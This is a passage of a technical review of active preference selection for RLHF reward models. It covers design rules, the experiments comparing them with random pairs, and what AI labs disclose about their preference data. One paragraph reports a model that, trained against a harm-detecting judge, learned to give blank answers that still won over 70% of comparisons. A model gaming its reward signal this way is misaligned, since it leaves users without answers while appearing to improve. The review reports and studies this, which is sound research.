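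| Nearly identical | 0.1 | −0.1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| More accurate but longer | 2 | −2 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| Somewhat better on both | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Much better on both | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.071 |

The last column is *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared difference in accuracy. A rater who sees two nearly identical responses chooses almost at random, and would do much the same if accuracy mattered twice as much. By this measure, the developer would need 400 ratings of the nearly identical pair to learn as much as from one rating of the pair that trades accuracy against length.

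*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) therefore recommends pairs with moderate score gaps and varied features. Simpler rules use only the scores. Entropy sampling, which picks the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50%, cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table. The maximum-difference rule, which picks the pair with the largest predicted score gap, selects the last row.

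### A D-optimal batch chosen before any rating

Ratings of a single pair can't determine both weights. If accuracy and brevity both mattered twice as much, raters would still split evenly between the more accurate response and the shorter one. Rating that pair twice gives an information matrix with a determinant of zero. Rating it once and the "somewhat better on both" pair once gives a determinant of 0.42, the highest for any two ratings in the table.

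Scheid and colleagues apply this idea to a whole batch before any rating begins. They run every prompt and response through a language model without its last layer to get the features, then calculate *x* for every pair of responses to the same prompt. They start by giving every pair an equal share of the rating budget. They then use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to repeatedly move some of the budget to the pair with the most uncertain score gap, until the plan is close to D-optimal. The developer multiplies each share by the total number of ratings and rounds the result, so some pairs may get several ratings. Raters can work through the batch in any order, and the developer fits the reward model once at the end.

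*p* is unknown before the first rating, so Scheid and colleagues leave out *p*(1 − *p*) and maximize the determinant of the sum of *x**x*ᵀ. This is equivalent to treating every pair as evenly matched. In the example, this plan replaces the "somewhat better" pair with the "much better" one because its features differ more. The true determinant falls from 0.42 to 0.28, for an efficiency of about 82%.

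A developer who already has a rough reward model can use its predictions for *p*. Shen and colleagues do this in rounds, refitting the reward model after each batch and applying the D-optimal calculation only to its last layer.

### Sending out the pair on which reward models disagree

A reward model can predict 50% because raters are divided or because it has not learned what they prefer. An ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same task, helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose all the members predict 50% for one pair, while for another pair half predict 20% and half predict 80%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the variance among members is zero for the first and 0.09 for the second. Rating the second pair will show which half is closer to the truth.

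This approach dates from the start of modern RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. They sampled many pairs of clips and asked people to compare the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. They called this rule "a crude approximation" and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. They would have preferred to calculate how much each answer would improve the final result, but left that to later work.

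Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, adapted the rule to language models at Google DeepMind. Training 100 separate reward models with nine billion parameters each would be very expensive, so they attached 100 small networks to one shared model, which made it less than 5% larger. Each small network also includes a random network that they never train, so the predictions differ until ratings bring them into agreement.

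For each of 64 prompts, the current language model writes sixteen responses. The ensemble predicts the result of all 120 possible comparisons, and the pair with the highest variance goes to the rater. After the 64 ratings, the researchers update the reward model, the ensemble and the language model, then repeat the process with new prompts and responses. One prompt was to classify a remark about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The method selects only responses, and Asghari and colleagues list selecting prompts as future work.

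Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. They use the curvature of the training loss, because a weight is uncertain if changing it barely worsens the fit. For a model with 70 million parameters, the full table of curvatures would have about five quadrillion entries, so they calculate it only for the last layer, where about 512 parameters need some 262,000 entries. They also choose comparisons differently, starting with a response that currently looks best and picking a rival by combining two scores, one for how strong the rival is and one for how uncertain the result would be. Some of the ratings therefore help refine the choice among good responses, instead of all going to the most uncertain comparisons.

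### Choosing the rater along with the pair

The methods so far treat raters as interchangeable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose the rater and the pair together in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each subject, such as law or music, they give each rater a number β that measures how consistently that person prefers the higher-scoring response. They multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula by β, so a rater with a β of zero chooses at random, and a comparison now contributes β²*p*(1 − *p*)*x**x*ᵀ.

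Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. For every available combination of pair and rater, predict *p* from the current reward model and calculate the information that the rating would add.
2. Choose the combination that would make the determinant of the total information largest.
3. Ask that rater to compare that pair.
4. Refit the reward model with the new answer.

A shortcut from matrix algebra keeps the computation in the second step manageable. If *H* is the information matrix for the data collected so far, a new rating multiplies its determinant by 1 + β²*p*(1 − *p*)*x*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*. The algorithm can therefore rank every combination by this number.

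Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent rater is not always the most informative. The table gives β²*p*(1 − *p*) for two raters and two score gaps:

| Score gap between the responses | Rater with β = 1 | Rater with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The more consistent rater can detect a small gap between two responses that the less consistent rater often misses. When the gap is large, the more consistent rater picks the better response more than 99% of the time, which confirms the order but gives little information about the size of the gap. The less consistent rater picks it 88% of the time, and how often that rater picks the worse response indicates how far apart the two are.

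Liu and colleagues infer that a developer should not give all legal questions to lawyers. This goes further than their proof, which assumes that all raters have the same underlying preferences and differ only in random error. If people without legal training consistently prefer confident but wrong answers, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher. A developer using the method would also have to estimate β for each rater and subject from earlier ratings that identify the rater.

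### A better reward model or a better language model

D-optimal plans make the reward model's weights precise, but the developer wants a good language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 2025 paper, cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. In 2026, three research groups proposed different goals to replace the usual one of precise weights.

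Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want the reward model to identify the preferred response in every pair. Suppose the estimated score gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty selects the first pair. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the second, because any gap between 1 and 5 favors the same response in the first pair. Their rule therefore concentrates ratings on near-ties, where halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to identify the preferred response.

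Mistakes on near-ties also do the least harm. If the true scores of two responses differ by 0.1 points, choosing the worse one loses 0.1 points. Scheid and colleagues therefore measured success by how many points the chosen response loses compared with the best one. Zhao and Jun object that this measure ignores whether the reward model can rank the second-best response above the third. This matters during reinforcement learning, when the language model produces responses of every quality and the reward model has to score them all.

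Han and colleagues aim directly at the final language model. They analyze direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. They prove that the trained model's expected shortfall from the best achievable one is governed by

trace(*I* Σ⁻¹) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of ratings, Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each parameter, and *I* measures how strongly each parameter affects the language model's responses.

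Suppose there are two parameters, each pair informs only one of them, and an error in the first does nine times as much damage as an equal error in the second. If a share *w* of the ratings goes to the first parameter, the trace is proportional to 9/*w* + 1/(1 − *w*). The D-optimal plan splits the ratings equally, which gives 20. Assigning three-quarters of them to the first parameter gives 16, so the developer can get the same result with a fifth fewer ratings. But the data will be less useful for a later model in which the second parameter matters more. The proof also determines the shortfall only up to constant factors, and Σ leaves out *p*(1 − *p*), so the plan with the smallest trace may not be exactly the best.

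Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, also weight errors by their effect on the language model, but for developers who get most of their ratings from another AI model. Such judges can be biased, and the way pairs are selected can make those biases distort the estimates. Suppose a judge overstates people's preference for the longer response by ten percentage points. If the longer response is the more accurate one in half of all pairs, the bias does not affect the estimated weight on accuracy. If a selection rule happens to favor pairs in which the longer response is more accurate 80% of the time, the bias will inflate that weight.

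Du and colleagues therefore use some human ratings to estimate the judge's bias and people's preferences together. They count only the information about people's preferences that remains after allowing for the bias. This makes pairs in which the more accurate response is the shorter one more valuable. The method needs a good description of how the judge may deviate from people's preferences, and they show that errors in this description can turn the method's advantage into a disadvantage.

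### Where the assumptions fail

Most of these calculations treat the features as fixed, which is reasonable if the developer trains only the last layer of the reward model. But developers often train the whole network, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey. Two responses with very different features at the start may then end up with similar ones, and a batch that was D-optimal for the old features may not be for the new ones. Keeping the features fixed avoids this problem, but if they don't capture something people care about, more ratings will not correct the error.

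The methods also need a stable population of raters. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Lasting disagreement is harder to handle. If half the raters want short answers and half want thorough ones, a rule that selects near-ties can keep selecting the same pair, even though more ratings will not settle it. New instructions or a new group of raters can also change the preferences that the earlier ratings were meant to measure.

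Uncertainty estimates are the third weak point. The members of Asghari and colleagues' ensemble share nearly all of their network. If that shared part cannot detect a false citation, the members may all score the wrong response well above the right one, and the pair will never reach a rater. Asghari and colleagues mention modeling uncertainty deeper in the network as a possible improvement.

Training the language model makes all three problems worse, because the responses change as well. A batch chosen in advance contains only responses from the starting model. Han and colleagues prove that a plan based on the starting model is nearly as good as the ideal one if the trained model ends up close enough to the starting model, but the developer can't know beforehand whether it will.

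The alternative is to collect ratings during training. Asghari and colleagues compare updating the models after every 64 ratings with retraining them after every 25,600. Frequent updates keep the pairs relevant to the current model, but training has to wait for raters to finish each small batch. The raters in that study were simulated, so they answered at once. Human raters took three to five seconds to compare each pair of video clips in Christiano and colleagues' study, but they would need much longer to compare two long answers about tax law. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proposes a compromise in which an optimal-design rule selects a batch of comparisons between updates, so that many raters can work at the same time.

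Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that pairs of responses drawn at random from the current model are already so informative that a selection rule adds little. The rule they tested made each round of rating and training take about 20 times as long.

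## Experiments comparing designed with random preference data

Researchers have tested active preference selection against random selection since modern RLHF began, and the first results were mixed. In some of the robot and Atari tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, choosing pairs by the disagreement of three reward models worked worse than choosing them at random. For this comparison, a program generated the ratings from the true scores, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game. The timing of the ratings made a clearer difference. When the researchers gathered them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely. Better selection also could have saved little money, because training an Atari agent took about $25 of computing and 5,000 ratings, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage.

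In spring 2026, two studies of language models reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models, on 200,000 prompts about subjects such as writing, coding and science. They simulated the human rater with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. Google had trained this reward model on human ratings. For each pair of responses, they used the reward model's scores to calculate the probability that the rater would choose each one, then drew the choice at random according to those probabilities, so the lower-scoring response sometimes won.

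They compared four methods:

| Method | Who writes the responses | Which pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | A random pair |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 ratings | A random pair |
| Online | A model updated after every 64 ratings | Two of 16 responses, at random |
| Exploration | A model updated after every 64 ratings | The two of 16 responses that most divide a 100-member ensemble |

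The measure of progress was the average probability, across 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated rater would prefer the trained model's response over the starting model's. Exploration with fewer than 20,000 ratings matched offline training with 200,000.

That tenfold saving comes from comparing the bottom row with the top one, so it combines the effect of choosing pairs with the effect of updating the models as ratings arrive. Comparing the bottom two rows comes close to isolating the effect of choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues conclude that updating and selection each bring "enormous gains", but they show the win rates for those two rows only as curves, so there is no published number for how much of the saving comes from selection.

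Some of the saving also comes from a change to the training algorithm. In earlier online methods, performance rose for a while and then fell sharply. If the reward model gives one response in a pair a 60% chance of being preferred, the training signal is +0.1 for that response and −0.1 for the other. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to both signals, so a constant of 0.02 would make them +0.12 and −0.08. This prevented the fall, and it is independent of which pairs the rater sees.

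The study is also the source of a much larger figure, a thousandfold saving at one million ratings, but this is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5(*n*/*a*)^(−*b*)

to the results of each method, where *n* is the number of ratings and *a* and *b* are fitted numbers. They then extended the offline curve to a billion ratings, 5,000 times as many as they had used. A tenfold saving at 20,000 ratings and a thousandfold saving at one million together imply that *b* is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at one million ratings would be about 70-fold.

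### No consistent gain over random pairs

Oh and colleagues tested four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks: avoiding harmful answers, giving helpful ones, and following general instructions. They used 10,000 examples per task and trained the models with DPO. In both arms, the current model wrote the responses and an AI judge rated them. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers ran each selection method three times for every combination of task, judge and model.

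They reported 27 such combinations. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of them and active selection in 10. Some of the differences were large in one direction or the other:

| Task | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
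| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% |
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% |

A split of 17 to 10 is only weak evidence that random selection is better, but active selection clearly gave no dependable advantage. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations with judges from the GPT-5 family, the strongest in the study.

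Active selection seemed to protect one fragile model. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with either of two weaker judges, its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 percentage points under random selection and hardly changed under active selection. The random runs varied widely. With one of the judges, it looks as if one of the three runs lost nearly 30 points and the other two lost almost nothing. But when Llama-3.2-3B trained on general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, it lost 9 points on average under active selection and gained 1 point under random selection.

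Active selection was also slow. One cycle of rating and training took 181 seconds instead of 9 on an H200 graphics processor, because the method has to score many candidate responses. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify. That is fair when an AI judge supplies cheap ratings, but human ratings cost more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the data behind the Skywork judge, estimates that each human-rated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. If the processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, so saving one or two human ratings per cycle would cover the added expense.

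### What counts as the random baseline

Different baselines explain much of the conflict between the two studies. The random arm in the study by Oh and colleagues already used fresh responses from the current model, so it resembles DeepMind's online method rather than its offline one. Both studies could be right if continual updating produces most of the tenfold saving, though they would still disagree about whether selection adds anything to online training.

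Newer evidence on that question favors selection. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, let an ensemble of reward models vote on the best of 20 responses to each prompt. If the votes are split, a rater compares two of the responses. If the members largely agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself and the language model trains on that label. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a separate AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, with a correction for the judge's liking for long answers:

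| Model | Random pairs | SEA, an earlier active method | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000 ratings) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO did better than random pairs while using about half as many ratings or fewer. But the random method had no ensemble to label extra pairs, so the table does not isolate the effect of selection either. The figures for random pairs and for the 8B model also come from single runs. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on the smallest model, in which they kept everything else in AERO the same but chose at random which prompts went to the rater. Averaged over three runs, selection by disagreement had a higher win rate at every number of ratings they compared. This is some of the cleanest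 evidence that selection itself can help, though it concerns the choice of prompts, while DeepMind's method chose only among responses.

Du and colleagues tested their method on votes from Chatbot Arena with 17 AI judges. It reduced the average loss from a poorly chosen response policy by 29.1% compared with another optimal design, one that ignores the judges' biases. The figure therefore measures the benefit of allowing for bias, not the gain over random pairs.

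Han and colleagues selected response pairs for offline training from 160,800 that people had already rated in a public Anthropic dataset. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on either 80,400 or 96,480 pairs, chosen by their design or arbitrarily. GPT-4.1 compared the models' responses with those people had preferred in the dataset, and the models trained on designed data had higher win rates at both sizes. At the smaller size, each selection used half the pool, so the two training sets should share about half their pairs, and the improvement came from the pairs that differed. In simulations that matched their theory exactly, their design also reduced the shortfall from the best achievable model by 4% to 44% compared with an earlier optimal design.

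### Which pairs a rule considers informative

The two 2026 studies also used very different selection rules. DeepMind's method selected for disagreement, while Oh and colleagues first chose the prompts on which the language model's responses were most uncertain, then chose the pairs with the largest gap in predicted reward. Rating pairs with a large gap usually adds little information.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) explains why this problem can grow during training. Early on, a large predicted gap may be wrong, and a rating can correct it. As the estimates improve, the model already ranks more of the large-gap pairs correctly. Oh and colleagues' negative result is therefore good evidence against the rule they tested, but weaker evidence against selection by disagreement. They acknowledge that they tried only one active method.

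A rule that selects responses by uncertainty can still collect uninformative comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyzes rules that favor responses whose quality is uncertain relative to a fixed reference. Suppose the reference is a good response and the only alternatives are two equally bad ones. Until a rater sees the good response, the quality gap between it and each bad one stays uncertain, so the rule keeps proposing the bad ones. The rater then compares the bad responses with each other, which gives no information about the good one.

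Li and Yan prove that one such algorithm has at least a 16% chance of remaining well short of the best policy for exp(*r*/β)/2 rounds, where *r* is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If *r*/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Neither of the spring 2026 studies used this kind of rule, but the example shows how an active method can waste ratings that random selection would have spread more widely.

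The best rule may also change as ratings accumulate. Zhao and Jun compared six selection rules on human ratings from Anthropic's dataset, adding 50 ratings at a time and averaging over 50 runs. The D-optimal rule did well early but then improved slowly. A rule that selected the pairs closest to a tie started slowly and caught up. Their own rule, which combines the two, predicted people's choices best. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) likewise recommends one pairing method when ratings are scarce and another when they are almost unlimited.

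Researchers do not yet agree on how to treat near-ties. Zhao and Jun seek them out, while AERO discards pairs if the ensemble's members typically predict a similar chance of winning for both responses. When Singhal and colleagues removed this filter, performance fell only slightly, so the filter probably contributed little to AERO's advantage.

### Simulated raters and real ones

Most of the favorable results come from raters that are more orderly than people. The rater in the AERO study always gives the same answer to the same comparison. DeepMind's simulated rater makes random errors, but it follows the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula that the reward model assumes. Its errors average out over many ratings, unlike lasting disagreements between people.

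*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection with both a program and people as raters, though on simulated control tasks rather than text. In the main experiments, the program always preferred the sequence of actions with the higher true score. The new active method matched or beat the alternatives on most of the twelve tasks, but performed so poorly on two that its average looked worse than that of its random version. With crowdsourced human ratings, none of the methods learned the preferences well, and no active version beat its random counterpart.

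This may mean that selection works poorly when raters disagree, or only that these ratings were too inconsistent for any method to work well. *ActiveDPO* supports the second explanation, since it predicts that different selection methods will perform similarly on very noisy data. The favorable results on Anthropic's dataset show that selection can still help with human ratings. In those tests, however, people had rated the pairs before the researchers selected them, so the results don't show how well raters would handle a stream of unusually difficult comparisons.

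Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated ratings more directly. On most Atari games, human ratings worked about as well as the same number of simulated ratings or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ratings. They suggest this may be because people made mistakes, contractors judged clips differently, or contractors worked at an uneven rate, which can concentrate the ratings on a narrow range of game situations. The uneven rate could affect a selection method that updates after every 64 ratings.

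Checking the ratings may matter more than choosing the pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data produced almost no gain. Performance improved steadily after Skywork's developers curated the data with human checks and automatic filtering. Most of the gain came from human work on fewer than 500,000 pairs, a few percent of the final collection. The choice of data can therefore matter even when pairs are plentiful, but the developers did not compute an optimal design.

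### Model size and the measure of success

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs from capable models are already informative. If so, selection may matter less as models grow. But size alone cannot explain the conflicting results, because their largest model had 7 billion parameters and the studies that favored selection used models with 8 and 9 billion. Oh and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

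Results may not carry over even between models of the same size. *ActiveDPO* reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned one Gemma model on two datasets, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preference data. One set produced the best result for one version and the worst for the other. A lab that tests data selection on a small model could therefore choose the wrong data for its large one.

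The outcome researchers measure also affects how useful selection appears. In an experiment by Zhao and Jun, better predictions of people's choices did not reliably lead to clearly better responses. Zhao and Jun trained reward models to predict human choices, then used each one to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models evaluated the picks. On average, Zhao and Jun's selection rule did better than all the others, but its advantage over D-optimal selection was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

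Win rates can mislead when the same judge both trains and tests a model. In one run, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with Beaver, a judge designed to detect harmful answers. The average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, and all 16 sampled responses were blank. The win rate still rose above 70%, presumably because Beaver scored blank answers as harmless. Asghari and colleagues also used one simulated rater for both training and testing, and they reported no separate benchmarks. Their published samples show that their models kept answering, but some of the measured improvement could still reflect quirks of the simulated rater. The AERO results are more reassuring because a different judge scored AlpacaEval.

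### The experiment that is still missing

No public experiment has compared active with random selection while people rated a frontier model's responses during its training. Christiano and colleagues collected live human ratings but compared the selection rules using simulated ones. The recent studies used models with at most 9 billion parameters and either AI raters or existing human ratings. They do not show how selection works for long conversations, AI agents that carry out tasks, or answers that only an expert can judge. Singhal and colleagues raise another untested case, a commercial chatbot that keeps learning from its users' choices between two responses.

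The main dispute would be settled by a factorial experiment that varied both when ratings are collected (before training or throughout it) and how pairs are chosen (randomly or by selection). Asghari and colleagues tested three of the four combinations, leaving out selected pairs rated before training. Han and colleagues tested selected and random pairs, but only with ratings collected before training. Testing all four combinations in one study would let researchers estimate what selection adds in each case and whether it becomes more or less useful when the model is continually updated.

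Collecting the ratings for such a study would not be very expensive. Four groups of 20,000 ratings would cost $8,000 to $56,000 at the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, though experts would charge more. If people preferred one trained model's answers to another's 52% of the time, researchers would need about 4,900 further comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to repeat the training several times, since single runs can collapse. Few people outside the largest AI companies can do that with a frontier model.

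## What AI labs disclose about their preference data, and what design would save them

The largest AI companies could run that experiment on their own models, and some may have done so privately. Their published documents describe how they choose the prompts and responses that people rate. The most detailed accounts date from 2022 to 2024.

### How the early assistants chose comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out its models. At first, customers rarely wrote instructions of the right kind, so OpenAI asked raters to write some. OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from any one customer, and filtered out personal information. These rules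 kept the prompts varied, but they weren't based on any estimate of how much each prompt would improve the reward model.

About 40 contractors labeled the data by ranking four to nine responses to each prompt. This collects comparisons quickly, because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. But the pairs are not independent, because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning the quirks of those ratings instead of the general pattern. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Each ranking is in effect a small block, and Bradley and Terry introduced their model in a 1952 paper on incomplete block designs.

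*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected preference data for its first assistant. Crowdworkers wrote to a model about any topic, chose the better of two responses and continued the conversation from there. In one phase, each response they saw was usually the best of 16, as judged by a reward model trained on earlier ratings. An algorithm therefore chose which responses to show, but it selected them for predicted quality rather than for how informative the rating would be. In the last phase, which lasted about five weeks and produced 22,000 comparisons, the researchers updated the models roughly once a week. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models, and an experiment that held the amount of data fixed supported this finding.

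They had considered a more selective approach, but hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

Meta collected far more data for *Llama 2* (2023), about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Raters wrote a prompt and compared responses from two variants of the model. The researchers ran the variants at different levels of randomness to make the responses differ. Before each round of training, Meta gathered ratings of the latest model's responses, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on responses unlike those it has seen. The researchers chose pairs over longer rankings to get a wider range of prompts, and left other strategies for future work.

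*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds. The two responses again came from different models, and the researchers made prompts more complex in areas where the model lagged. They trained only on pairs in which the rater found one response "better" or "significantly better" and discarded the closer ones. Anthropic had also dropped the weakest preferences.

The labs therefore paid for some ratings they did not use. If a fifth of ratings go unused and each costs $5, the lab pays $6.25 for each rating it uses. In theory, some near-ties are very informative, but Meta had a practical reason to distrust them. Llama 2's safety reward model predicted 94% of raters' choices when one response was significantly better, but only 55% when the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure. Raters also agreed with one another less on such pairs. A lab could save money by predicting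 which pairs it would discard and not sending them to raters, though it cannot know how strongly a rater will prefer one response until the rater answers.

### What labs have disclosed since 2025

Companies now disclose much less about their preference data than they used to. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched the public documents of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for answers to ten questions, including how developers chose prompts. Most of the useful detail came from papers published in 2022 and 2023, and Chalkidis called prompt selection "under-documented".

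Anthropic still uses preference data, according to its July 2026 documents for Claude Opus 5. In the system card, a report that accompanies the model, Anthropic states that workers from outside platforms help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists prompts and preference data among the text and images used in training. Anthropic does not explain how it chooses what these workers compare, either in the summary or in the card's passage about them.

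Researchers who publish their methods can be more specific. *TaP* (2025) collects responses to each prompt from 65 language models, which makes 2,080 possible pairs. To reduce the cost of rating, the researchers group the responses into five clusters by similarity and keep one from each, usually the one closest to the center, which leaves ten pairs. An algorithm therefore selects the responses, but it selects them for variety and does not estimate what a reward model would learn from each pair.

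Together, these sources give the following picture:

| Developer | Document | How the developer chose prompts or pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training summary for Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 documentation, August 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 reports, 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Llama 4 model card, April 2025 | Computed filter for quality, perhaps not for preference data |
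| Alibaba | Qwen 3 report, May 2025 | Not disclosed |
| *TaP* researchers | Research paper, 2025 | Computed, for variety |
| DeepSeek, Kimi, OLMo | Outside Chalkidis's survey | Not examined |

Chalkidis last updated the survey in September 2025, so it does not cover later reports from OpenAI, Google, Meta or Alibaba. It also omits OLMo, a fully open family of models whose developers may well explain more. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that open-source developers lead in transparency about training data.

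None of the documents in the table describes purely random selection either. The random baseline in published experiments is a simplification, since Meta deliberately paired different models and adjusted its prompts from round to round.

An older report shows that at least one company has used a computed rule to choose pairs of responses. For Qwen 2, according to Chalkidis, Alibaba's reward model picked the best and worst of several responses, and the language model trained on that pair. This is the maximum-difference rule, but it did not save any human ratings, because the reward model also judged which response was better.

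A lab that does not disclose its selection method may still have a sophisticated one. Chalkidis suggests several reasons why labs don't disclose this, including commercial secrecy, a shift of interest toward reasoning and agents, a lack of anything new to report, and greater use of AI-generated data. According to Asghari and colleagues, Google DeepMind researchers tested active preference selection on prompts from an internal collection that Google routinely uses to train its models. The absence of any mention in a model report doesn't show whether Google uses the method for Gemini.

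### AI judges and automatically checked tasks

Labs have also found ways to train models with fewer human comparisons. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example, kept human ratings for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, the model first criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. An AI judge, rather than a person, then chooses between pairs of answers.

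*Skywork-Reward-V2* gave its AI judges nearly the same written guidelines as its human raters. It also showed the judges up to eight pairs with notes on what a good answer required. In 2024 Meta's researchers wrote that models had generated most of the data for Llama 3's post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant.

AI judges weaken the financial case for choosing pairs carefully. At an illustrative price of one cent per AI rating, cutting 200,000 ratings to 20,000 saves only $1,800. But human ratings are still needed to find where the judge departs from people's preferences. A lab that can afford 5,000 of them has to choose which of the judge's decisions people should check. A random sample could miss a rare but serious bias, and if people check only the pairs the judge rates with low confidence, they would miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

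Labs that use written rubrics also have to choose which answers experts grade directly. A doctor might write one rubric that awards points for naming the right drug and for warning about side effects, and an AI judge can then apply it to thousands of answers. But the doctor still has to grade some answers to check that the high-scoring ones are good.

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right, so nobody needs to compare two responses. Liu and colleagues call training on these checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In group relative policy optimization, a prominent algorithm used in training DeepSeek-R1, the model attempts each task several times, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none scores above average, and the model learns almost nothing from the task.

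The choice of tasks therefore matters much as the choice of pairs does. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each task. If it succeeds half the time, it will almost never get 16 identical results. At a success rate of 95%, all 16 attempts succeed 44% of the time, and at 99%, 85% of the time. Very hard tasks also waste effort, because all 16 attempts often fail. If an expert charges $500 to write a task (again an illustrative price), a lab that buys 1,000 tasks and finds half of them much too easy has wasted $250,000.

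A simple filter can make the mix of tasks worse, as Meta found with Llama 3. Meta used earlier versions of the model to score programming answers for correctness and style, and at first kept only the answers that passed both checks. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hard prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which restored the balance between quality and difficulty.

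Because software can now check some tasks and AI models can judge responses, much of the design problem has moved from choosing response pairs to choosing tasks and deciding what people should verify. Human comparisons remain useful for tone, tact and other qualities that software cannot check, and Anthropic was still buying them in 2026.

### What fewer ratings would save

At DeepMind, continual updating and active selection together matched the results of 200,000 simulated ratings with fewer than 20,000. If the same held for human ratings, a lab would buy 180,000 fewer. The saving depends almost entirely on the price:

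| Price per rating | Basis for the price | Saving on 180,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 to $0.70 | Estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $18,000 to $126,000 |
| $5 | Illustrative, for a careful rater | $900,000 |
| $100 | Illustrative, for a specialist | $18 million |

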